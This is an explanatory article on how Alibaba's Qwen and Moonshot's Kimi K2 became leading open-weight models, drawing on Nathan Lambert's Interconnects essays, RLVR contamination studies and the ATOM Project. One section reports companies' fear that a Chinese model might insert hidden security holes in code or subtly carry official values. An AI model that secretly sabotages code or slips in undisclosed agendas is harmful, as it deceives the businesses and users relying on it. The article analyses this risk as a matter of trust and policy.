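# Interconnects on the rise of Chinese open-weight models

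## How Alibaba's Qwen became the usual open base model, 2023 to June 2025

Interconnects is a newsletter on training language models, open models and AI policy. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert has written it weekly since about 2023, according to Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026). Since 2025, much of it has been about the shift from American to Chinese open models. In 2023 and 2024, people who wanted a language model they could download and alter mostly chose one from an American company, usually Meta. By the middle of 2025, they most often chose a Qwen model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Other Chinese laboratories followed, including Moonshot AI with its Kimi models.

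Lambert and Florian Brand also publish a regular round-up of new open releases. In the August 2025 issue, *Latest open artifacts (#13)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) credited the new abundance of open models mostly to Qwen. They recalled that a year earlier, a delay at one laboratory could leave them with little to cover.

Lambert has a professional stake in his argument that America needs more open models. He worked for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that builds open models, and in *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects in June 2026, he recalls the lengths he went to in finishing two of them, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2. He now belongs to Trillium Labs, a non-profit whose page on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, lists him as its only member. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, he has also disclosed advising agreements with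 two companies, Arcee AI and Mercor.

### Open weights, base models and licences

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file for anyone to run. The developer of an open-source model also publishes the training data and code, under a licence that allows free use. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classes Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight and Ai2's OLMo as open-source. The developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights on their own servers.

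Qwen became the usual base model in the broad sense of the term, meaning a model that other people start from when they train their own version. In the narrower sense, a base model is one that has finished pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset.

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let people use, change, sell and share a model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. Meta's Llama licences add conditions, such as an acceptable-use policy and a "Built with Llama" label, so Lambert does not count them as open source.

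A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few parts of its network to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The name Qwen3-235B-A22B means that the model has 235 billion parameters in total and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

### From Llama and Mistral to Qwen

The usual open base model went from Llama to Mistral, back to Llama and then to Qwen, with long overlaps. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the August 2025 essay in which Lambert argued for new American open models, attributes its popularity with researchers partly to sizes that fitted common graphics processors (GPUs). Llama 2 followed in July. The French company Mistral released Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral in December, and by April 2024 total downloads of European models had nearly caught up with those of American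 ones. Llama 3, released that same month, restored Meta's position. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September.

Lambert's essay measures the change by comparing downloads of model families. Llama 2 had about 60 million downloads compared with 10 million for Qwen1.5, though Alibaba had published twice as many models. One generation later, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had both passed 120 million, and Llama 3 led by only 20 million.

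In the first of these comparisons, the essay misdates Qwen1.5, placing its release shortly after Llama 2's, in the summer of 2023. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) dates Llama 2 to July 2023, the first Qwen to September 2023 and Qwen1.5 to February 2024. Llama 2 therefore had about seven more months to accumulate downloads. That hardly explains a sixfold lead, but the early gap was probably a little smaller than the essay suggests. Release timing also strengthens the second comparison, because Qwen2.5 nearly caught up with a family whose first models came out five months earlier.

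In published research the change came later. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched well-cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that named an open model in the title or abstract, and kept those whose work required the model's weights. They found 66 such papers for Mistral, 58 for Llama 2, 50 for Llama 3, and 17 for the first Qwen and Qwen1.5 combined. The count shows how far behind Qwen began, but it is weak evidence about 2025, because the study did not include Qwen2.5 and citations take time to build up.

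Lambert's writing suggests several reasons for the catch-up but no way to weigh them against each other. The most practical is size. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 with six conventional models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus two mixture-of-experts models. The smallest model in Meta's Llama 4 had 109 billion parameters. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study* (2025), the developer Simon Willison reckoned that the two smallest Qwen3 models should run on an iPhone and the 32-billion one on his 64-gigabyte Mac. A university group with one or two GPUs faces much the same hardware limits.

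All of Qwen3 also came under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies and researchers could easily work out what they were allowed to do with it. Alibaba released new generations often, in September 2023, February 2024, September 2024 and April 2025. The models were good at mathematics and code, the two subjects in which a computer can most easily check an answer. Alibaba also published Qwen2.5-Math, a separate line with extra training in mathematics.

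DeepSeek, another Chinese company, added competition among the most capable open models. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in January 2025, under permissive terms. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert writes that Meta was expected to match both Qwen at every size and DeepSeek at the frontier. R1 also gave other laboratories a training recipe, in which they train a model on worked examples of reasoning, apply large-scale reinforcement learning, and then tune it to human preferences.

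Alibaba used nearly the same recipe for its two leading Qwen3 models, as Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025) noted on the day of release. It trained the smaller models on the outputs of the larger ones, a method called distillation. *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, in an AI news digest, said the new family might replace R1, which had been the best open-weight model for four months. Lambert went further, writing, "For the time being, the default is Qwen." He added that this was the first time Alibaba had clearly displaced Llama.

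His post has some weak spots, most of which he pointed out himself. The impressive scores came from models in reasoning mode, which favors them in comparisons with rivals that had no such mode yet. After briefly trying the models, he thought they were less robust than the best available. He also had to correct a claim about base versions, the models before instruction training, which matter most to anyone studying what later training adds. He first wrote that Alibaba had released them for every model, but learned some days later that it had held back those of the two largest, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters.

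### What researchers do with the weights

The choice of starting model matters because researchers work directly on its weights, as the CSET study shows. They fine-tuned a model in 67 per cent of the 258 sampled papers that needed weights. In about 27 per cent they examined a model's internal workings, and in the same share they compressed one to make it cheaper to run. Smaller numbers of papers involved continued pretraining, merging models or testing hardware. Miller and colleagues also gathered 137 papers that used closed models, in which researchers almost always only entered prompts and studied the replies. Researchers at American organisations contributed to 64 per cent of the open-model papers, so a shift towards Chinese weights affects a good deal of the work in American laboratories.

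Starting from the same model lets research groups compare results, but they can mistake a quirk of that model for a general fact about language models. This happened in 2025 in the most fashionable area of the field.

That area was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The term comes from Tülu 3, one of the Ai2 models that Lambert worked on, and DeepSeek R1 made the method popular, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, recount. It works like this. The model receives a question with a known answer, say a mathematics problem, and writes a group of solutions, perhaps eight. A program extracts the final answer from each and compares it with the right one. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, then turns each reward *r* into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

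advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions a little more likely and the tokens of the wrong ones a little less likely, and the cycle repeats with another question.

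The formula helps explain why researchers liked Qwen. When all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. RLVR therefore needs a starting model that already gets some answers right, and a university group with little computing power can't waste much of it on such questions. Qwen was strong in mathematics and small enough to train, and its scores rose well in training. By June 2025 it was "the de facto choice for RLVR research" outside the large companies, according to a paper written to test what those rising scores meant.

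### Training on a coin toss

That paper is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the University of Washington, with Lambert as a co-author. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly with GRPO on the same questions, changing only the reward rule. They then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, of which it had solved 49.4 per cent before training.

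| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 tries before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, which carries no information about mathematics, produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The team then repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when wrong labels were rewarded. Meta's Llama 3 models and Ai2's OLMo 2 barely changed or got worse under spurious rewards. Two methods that other groups had recently published, one of which trained on a single example, also gave good results on Qwen but often none on other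 models.

Lambert had announced the finding two weeks earlier, on 27 May, in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, with somewhat lower preliminary figures (15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones). He said his part was mostly helping to work out why random rewards had any effect.

The first half of the explanation is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in code. It wrote Python in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and simply predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose above 90 per cent, and accuracy rose with it. Shao and colleagues also tested the connection without any training, by forcing every answer to begin with a promise to use Python.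 Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose by 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6.

The second half of the explanation is how random rewards could strengthen a habit. On average the random advantages cancel out, but GRPO also clips its updates so that no token's probability moves too far in one step, typically by no more than a fifth either way. For a token with a probability of 0.5, this leaves a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and the algorithm corrects drift in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm corrects only downward drift. Tokens that were likely to begin with therefore tend to become likelier. When the team switched clipping off, the steady rise disappeared, and individual runs went up or down by chance.

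A month later, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a less flattering account. They suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining, so they gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of them from the truncated text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which were too recent to be in Qwen2.5's training data, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

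They also built a test from randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen on it. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards badly damaged the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked test problems, rather than talent for mathematics, explain Qwen's earlier gains from random rewards. Qwen did have mathematical talent, though. With correct rewards, it surpassed the best of sixteen attempts by the model before this training, which Llama could not do.

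The partial-prompt test is convincing, and *Spurious Rewards* itself reports a result that supports the same conclusion. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training cutoff, rewards other than ground truth changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The arithmetic test is less conclusive because long sums differ from word problems in more than their novelty, and a habit of writing code may help less with them.

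Besides code and memory, a third factor was the prompt, which heavily affected Qwen's starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team as the first paper, found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points on MATH-500 without any training. Wu and colleagues likewise found that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the performance the model already had without the official chat template.

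Later work has upheld the warning but disagreed about the explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested Llama on logic puzzles and found two kinds of task on which spurious rewards helped it, which suggests that the match between model and task matters more than the model family. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything directly. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ, so contamination could not fully explain the effect. That argument rests on the Llama result, because QwQ is another Alibaba model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributed the gains to memorisation, which it traced to particular layers of the network. Shao and colleagues revised their abstract in February 2026 and still gave clipping as the cause.

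Whoever is right, results from Qwen alone can mislead researchers. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi report in their survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76 per cent on MATH-500 when trained with clean rewards, and 72 per cent when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30 per cent. A researcher who had tried only Qwen would have concluded that bad data hardly affects RLVR.

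Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he loved the Qwen models and that the finding only made them "messier to do science on". His remedy was to repeat experiments on more open models. He suspected that Alibaba had trained on MATH test set questions with the numbers changed, but nobody outside the company could confirm this without the training data. He also thought that academic experiments used too little computing power to show what reinforcement learning can do at the scale of the leading companies, where he expected it to teach models new behaviour as well as bring out existing behaviour.

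### Companies that would not use it

The missing training data troubled companies for other reasons. In his post on the Qwen3 release, on 28 April 2025, Lambert wrote that open weights seemed to be the most effective way for Chinese firms to win market share in the United States. Just over a week later, he argued in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models were Chinese. This held even for companies that would run the models on their own machines and whose engineers knew that weights cannot send data to China.

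These companies feared what the models might produce. A model might write code with a hidden security hole, a danger that became more immediate as models began to run code themselves. It might also bring Chinese official values into a Western business too subtly to notice. Lambert thought the current models were very likely safe, but no one could prove it without the training data, and many people expected the risk to grow as AI became more important to geopolitics. He conceded that it could make sense for a cautious IT department to refuse them. In an independent reading, *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Willison (2025) also traces the problem to the closed training data, and adds that Qwen 3 certainly has built-in opinions about the status of Taiwan.

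Lambert was more relaxed about censorship. He cited SpeechMap, a project that records which questions models refuse. Chinese models dodged many questions about China, but some answered questions on American political topics more freely than American models did. Microsoft's "de-censored" version of a DeepSeek model refused outright more often than any other model built on DeepSeek V3.

The evidence for the reluctance itself is thin. Lambert admitted that it is hard to find public proof of things companies do not do, and asked readers to trust his hearsay. He also disclosed that he stood to gain if he was right, since companies that ruled out the Chinese models and disliked the licences on Llama and Google's Gemma might turn to his own project, OLMo. Download figures cannot confirm or refute his claim, because they do not show who downloaded a model or whether anyone used it. Still, his account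 fits the different positions of the two groups, since a researcher can train Qwen for one paper and then delete it, while a bank that builds on Qwen has to answer for any code it writes. In the spring of 2025, "the default is Qwen" was much more accurate for researchers than for companies such as banks.

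## Kimi K2 and the call for American open models, July to December 2025

Qwen had won over researchers mostly with models small enough to run on a university's hardware. On 11 July 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, a very large model with 1.04 trillion parameters that uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens and published both the pretrained base model and a version trained to follow instructions.

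K2's modified MIT licence requires a company to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if its commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users or takes in more than $20 million a month. Lambert describes this condition in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, about the model's November successor. He found the condition reasonable, but because of it he declined to call K2 open source.

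Moonshot built K2 for agents, programs in which a model calls tools such as a search engine or a file editor and uses the results to choose its next step. Unlike DeepSeek R1, K2 answers without first writing out a long chain of reasoning.

### How Moonshot trained it

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025), describes a model very similar to DeepSeek V3, with the same 61 layers and attention mechanism. Moonshot raised the number of experts, the subnetworks that a mixture-of-experts model selects from, from 256 to 384, with eight still chosen for each token. It also halved the number of attention heads, the units that weigh earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one, from 128 to 64. Keeping 128 heads would have lowered the model's prediction error by about 1 per cent at most, while adding 83 per cent to the computation needed to run it on a text of 128,000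 tokens. Moonshot chose 64 because agents accumulate long texts.

The more original part was the optimizer, the rule for changing the weights based on the model's errors on each batch of text. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients, which indicate how the weights should change, and makes all the directions in that total about equally strong so that a few don't dominate. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, models learned substantially more from the same data and computing power when trained with Muon instead of AdamW.

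Training large models with Muon sometimes made attention logits grow uncontrollably. An attention head computes a "query" and a "key" for each token, then multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a logit, which sets how much attention the first token pays to the second. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the logits quickly passed 1,000, a level at which training usually becomes unstable and sometimes fails. One existing remedy caps the logits, but the queries and keys can keep growing. Another normalises the keys, but this doesn't work with K2's memory-saving form of attention because the model never assembles complete keys when it runs.

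Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. While the model processes a batch, the software records the largest logit in each head. Muon then updates the weights as usual. After the update, the software checks each head's record against a threshold of 100, and for any head above it computes

γ = 100 ÷ largest logit

and multiplies both the query weights and the key weights by √γ. If a head's largest logit was 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights are halved and the same input would now give a logit of about 100. Heads below the threshold stay as they were. There is one complication: all heads share the part of the key that encodes a token's position, so shrinking it for one head would disturb the others. For that part Moonshot leaves the key alone and multiplies the head's query by the full γ.

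During K2's training, the largest logits rose quickly to 100, stayed there, and settled at a lower level after about 30 per cent of the steps. Bai and colleagues report no sudden jump in the training error throughout the run. They also had a model reword their good text to get more training data from it. An early version of K2 trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 28.9 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8 per cent for one trained ten times on the original text.

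Ordinary text contains few records of agents at work, so Moonshot generated them. The team collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones for fields such as financial trading and robot control. They created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and wrote tasks for them with criteria for success. Language models simulated the users, and a simulator carried out the tool calls, tracked their effects and sometimes returned failures. Another model checked each record against the criteria, and only those that met them went into the training data. A model that judges simulated work may miss the simulator's mistakes. Moonshot acknowledged that simulation has limits, and used real code and tests for programming tasks.

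Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. For tasks where a program could check the answer, it used RLVR, which academic groups had been studying mostly on Qwen. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 compared its own answers with one another using written criteria.

| Test | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, one attempt) | 65.8 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
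| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 53.7 | 46.9 | 37.0 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.5 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.1 | 68.4 | 62.9 | 74.9 | 66.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

These percentages come from Moonshot's report, which includes some scores published by the rival models' makers. Kimi K2 has a very large lead over other open models in repairing software. But Moonshot ran every model without extended reasoning, the mode in which the best closed models were strongest.

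### Lambert's three conclusions

Lambert responded on Interconnects the following week with *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. He concluded that DeepSeek was far from the only Chinese lab of its quality, that China was approaching or had reached the frontier, and that the West was falling even further behind on open models.

Evidence that Lambert was right about DeepSeek came within weeks. Willison's (2025) list of Chinese open-weight releases in July included none from DeepSeek. Alibaba updated its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 21 July and released a 480-billion-parameter coding model the next day. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-4.5 on 28 July. According to *Latest open artifacts (#12)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025), the Qwen update already had better published scores than K2. On benchmarks, K2 had therefore been the best open model "by a clear margin", as Lambert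 had put it, for about ten days. K2 does owe its architecture to DeepSeek, though, whose openness had made it easier for others to catch up.

China was certainly approaching the frontier, as the second conclusion says, but it had probably not "reached" it. In testimony to Congress that spring, the policy researcher Tim Fist had put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models. *Build an American Third-Path for AI* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured open models as six to ten months behind closed ones through most of 2025, apparently in cyber skills. Neither figure is about K2 in particular. Lambert himself estimated a gap of months in November.

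The West was plainly behind on open models in July. Lambert thought the best American one was "maybe" Llama 4 Maverick, and that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all released obviously more useful models with more permissive licences. A reader replied that another American model, also based on Llama, was above Maverick in the public rankings. In Moonshot's comparison of base models, K2 beat Maverick by 15 points in writing code and 12 in recalling facts, but was slightly worse on graduate-level science. Willison, who had no stake in an American open-model project, likewise wrote on 30 July that the best open-weight models now came from China. Six days later he called OpenAI's new open models "very impressive".

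### Computing power and publicity

Lambert also concluded that limits on computing power, such as those imposed by American controls on chip exports, would slow Chinese laboratories without stopping them. Moonshot had trained K2 with about as much computing as DeepSeek used for V3, and K2 was a much better model. K2 had slightly more training text than V3 and slightly fewer active parameters. Under a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for K2 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. Moonshot used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market as a version of its H100 with slower connections.

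That seems right for training, but the estimate covers only the final pretraining run, not experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. By November Lambert had heard that demand for K2's successor was overwhelming Moonshot's servers, and he expected access to chips for running models to become the main constraint.

Lambert expected the public to react more quietly to K2 than it had to R1. He said R1 had drawn in people far outside the technical community because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, and that the public had since learned from the $5 million figure quoted for DeepSeek V3 that a final training run could be cheap. K2 still spread quickly among developers. Moonshot had offered early access even to small social media accounts, and it made K2 compatible with Anthropic's programming interface, so people could use it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.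 Within days, K2 had overtaken xAI's new Grok 4 in use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Lambert and Brand disclosed that three leading Chinese laboratories had recently asked Lambert to collaborate or promote their work, and that no Western ones had.

The better test of his forecast came in early November, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which does reason at length and can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. Xu (2025), in *Kimi Kimi on the Wall*, noted that the firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models, ahead of OpenAI's. Yet investors had learned to expect such releases, and Nvidia's shares did not fall 17 per cent in a day, as they had after R1. Shares in Alibaba, one of Moonshot's main investors, did fall, but because of weak consumer spending.

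Lambert's assessment of K2 Thinking was more careful than his July essay. If forced to choose, he would put the gap in raw performance at "4-6+ months", and he pointed out that Chinese laboratories release their models sooner after training than Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes the visible gap smaller. He thought the Chinese laboratories were strong on the main public benchmarks but lacked the private tests of everyday use that American companies had built up. He expected Chinese models to win more attention than revenue, especially outside America. He hadn't yet tested the model at length and relied partly on early reports.

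*Kimi K2 Thinking*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point behind GPT-5, but drew surprisingly little enthusiasm from users. It also contrasts Moonshot's 44.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with an outside figure of 23.9 per cent. That gap is less serious than it looks, because Moonshot tested the model with search and other tools. The lack of enthusiasm is a stronger reason for doubt, and it fits Lambert's view that good benchmark scores come before good everyday behaviour.

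### The American DeepSeek Project and ATOM

Lambert had proposed an American response a week before K2 came out. In *The American DeepSeek Project*, published on Interconnects on 4 July, he set himself the goal of building a model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 within two years that would be fully open, including its data, code and training logs. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing. He wanted to build it at Ai2, his employer, so he was in effect also arguing for funding for his own work.

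Part of his case was about trust. Some companies, for example, already avoided Chinese models because they worried about hidden security holes. He argued that fine-tuning alone could not fix many such problems, and gave the example of R1-1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned by the American search company Perplexity. He thought only different incentives and newly pretrained models would help.

On 4 August he relaunched the idea in Interconnects as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. He argued that researchers need open models to develop new architectures and training methods. Because the best open models were now Chinese, researchers in America and elsewhere would increasingly build on Chinese work. In his view, the benefits of sharing a technology go largely to whoever makes it, so leadership in AI research would move to China and American industry would suffer later.

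For the claim that the best models were Chinese, Lambert cited two public rankings. Chinese organisations had made all of the top ten open models on LMArena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and the top three on Artificial Analysis. His adoption figures showed a turning point:

- American and Chinese models each had about 300 million cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, and the Chinese total was growing faster.
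- Derivatives of Qwen made up more than 40 per cent of new language models appearing there each month.
- Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen from nearly 50 per cent in the autumn of 2024 to 15 per cent.

The download totals cover only six developers, two of them Chinese, and include every download since 2023, so they are weak evidence of which models people preferred that summer. The shares of new derivatives are better evidence because they reflect recent decisions to build on a model, though a derivative may be anything from a company's product to a student's exercise. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) gives some outside support, describing Qwen and DeepSeek as the bedrock of academic AI research in China and many other countries.

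ATOM's main request was for at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading GPUs. Elsewhere the same text called for several such clusters, and by November the project's website recommended "multiple labs". Lambert put the cost of access to 10,000 GPUs at $100 million or more, as Slashdot reported. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost about $175 million a year, which is consistent with his July estimate. Such a cluster is much larger than one training run requires, since 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could repeat K2's pretraining in roughly nine days. Lambert wanted the remaining capacity for experiments, which make up most of the work, and he wanted results within six to twelve months.

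### What the White House offered

On 23 July, between the two proposals, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The section on open models, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), resembles Lambert's argument. It calls open models essential for academic research and says America needs "leading open models founded on American values". Lambert had co-written Ai2's submission to the plan and spoken privately with White House staff, which may explain the resemblance.

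The practical measures were smaller. According to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, the administration wanted to make it easier to rent computing power without a long contract, expand the National AI Research Resource (which gives researchers computing power, data and models), and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It left developers to decide whether to release their models. Nothing in the plan's section on open models would pay for a large open-model laboratory. Lambert welcomed the plan but warned that spreading computing power across all of academia would leave too little in any one place to train a leading model. ATOM repeated the point twelve days later.

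Under the plan, a federal agency would also test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Lambert took this as a sign that a ban on Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely for the time being. He was glad, as he had argued earlier in Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* that encouraging better Western models would be far easier than banning Chinese ones.

### Objections

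America's closed laboratories may keep the country ahead whatever happens to open models. They had the best models and far more computing power than ATOM was asking for. Lambert largely conceded this in July, writing that "the corporations will win". His target was fully open models in 2027 that were as capable as the best models of 2025. But he argued that closed companies concentrate on their next model, while outside researchers can pursue ideas that take two, five or ten years to produce results. His example was the Transformer, the network design behind all the leading language models, which Google researchers published openly. But the Transformer came out of a large company and spread through a paper, so it is better evidence for publishing research than for publishing weights.

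ATOM's argument is weakest where it moves from Chinese models to Chinese leadership in research. Downloads and derivatives measure use, and rankings measure model quality, but none of them shows who makes the discoveries. American researchers can download Qwen as easily as Chinese researchers can. Testing the claim would require tracking influential papers over several years to see whether the countries they came from changed along with the models they used. ATOM cited Qwen's dominance in RLVR research as an example, but many of those researchers worked in America, so it shows dependence on a Chinese model rather than a loss of leadership. Lambert's ATOM Report of 2026 measured adoption in more detail.

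Later use of K2's methods suggests that both sides have a point. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how Nvidia's training software came to support K2's optimizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using QK-Clip, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cites Moonshot's findings as one reason for choosing 64 attention heads in a model for the South Korean government's sovereign AI project. Moonshot gained influence over how others build models, as Lambert predicted, but its competitors also got the results for free.

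Private companies might also have filled the gap without a national project, and some began to do so almost at once. OpenAI had postponed its open-weight model on the day K2 came out, citing safety tests. Many people blamed K2 for the delay, though someone at OpenAI told Lambert that this was very likely untrue. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August, the day after ATOM's launch. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In November Ai2, Lambert's employer, released Olmo 3 with its training data and code. On its website, The ATOM Project called the 32-billion-parameter version the best fully open language model yet.

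| Model | Developer | Release in 2025 | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | 11 July | 1.04 trillion | Modified MIT |
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba, China | 22 July | 480 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, China | 28 July | 355 billion | MIT |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 5 August | about 120 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Ai2, US | 20 November | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 |

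On 23 November ATOM added a list of American developers to its site and acknowledged that about as many American laboratories as Chinese ones, around twenty, were releasing high-quality models. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, matched or beat Chinese models of its size. Google, IBM and Microsoft kept releasing small models, Stanford had published a base model of about 30 billion parameters, and the start-up Arcee was developing Trinity, a family of mixture-of-experts models. Reflection, another start-up, had raised $2 billion but not yet released a model. Meta had not released a new Llama model since the disappointing Llama 4.

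ATOM answered that American models tended to be smaller and have more restrictive licences, so they had less effect. This was fair about size but less so about licences, since gpt-oss and Olmo 3 had simpler terms than K2. Lambert had also argued that companies might stop releasing open models because they earn little from giving them away. By December, American companies had greatly eased the shortage of good small and medium-sized open models, but nobody in America had released a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3.

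## Measuring and explaining the Chinese lead, January to June 2026

The download totals Lambert used to launch ATOM in August 2025 covered only six developers. Over the next months, he and Brand built a wider count, which covered 1,152 language models by January 2026, when Lambert used it for Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. The full study, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), followed in April. It tracked about 1,500 models and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in the summer of 2025 and then pulled further ahead.

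### How they counted

The study covers models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text. It leaves out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, because small specialised models can dominate download counts without much influence on the technology. A download is any web request for a model's files on Hugging Face, whether from a person or a script. Hugging Face supplied monthly figures for the leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, Lambert and Brand have used their own program to record every public model's download total each day.

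The older figures had many unexplained spikes. To remove them, the two filtered out days when a model's count fell more than 2.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of its daily counts. They cleaned only the data up to July 2025, then added raw monthly increases to that baseline from August on. China's lead was 23 million downloads at that point and 428 million seven months later, so about 95 per cent of it built up in the uncleaned part of the series. The lead is probably real, but some of its growth may consist of spikes that the earlier method would have removed.

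Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by the Hugging Face tag that names a model's parent. They counted a derivative if its parent was on their list and it had more than five downloads, and they excluded copies that only convert a model to a format for home computers. They assigned each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters, so a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further counts as Chinese. Some spam still got through: they write that Qwen became the most popular parent as early as June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's jump to spam and report that Meta led in the second half of the year.

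### An Alibaba lead

By the start of March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier the Americans had led by 177 million to 97 million. (Lambert and Brand also mention a total of more than 3 billion, but the three regions add up to 2.04 billion.)

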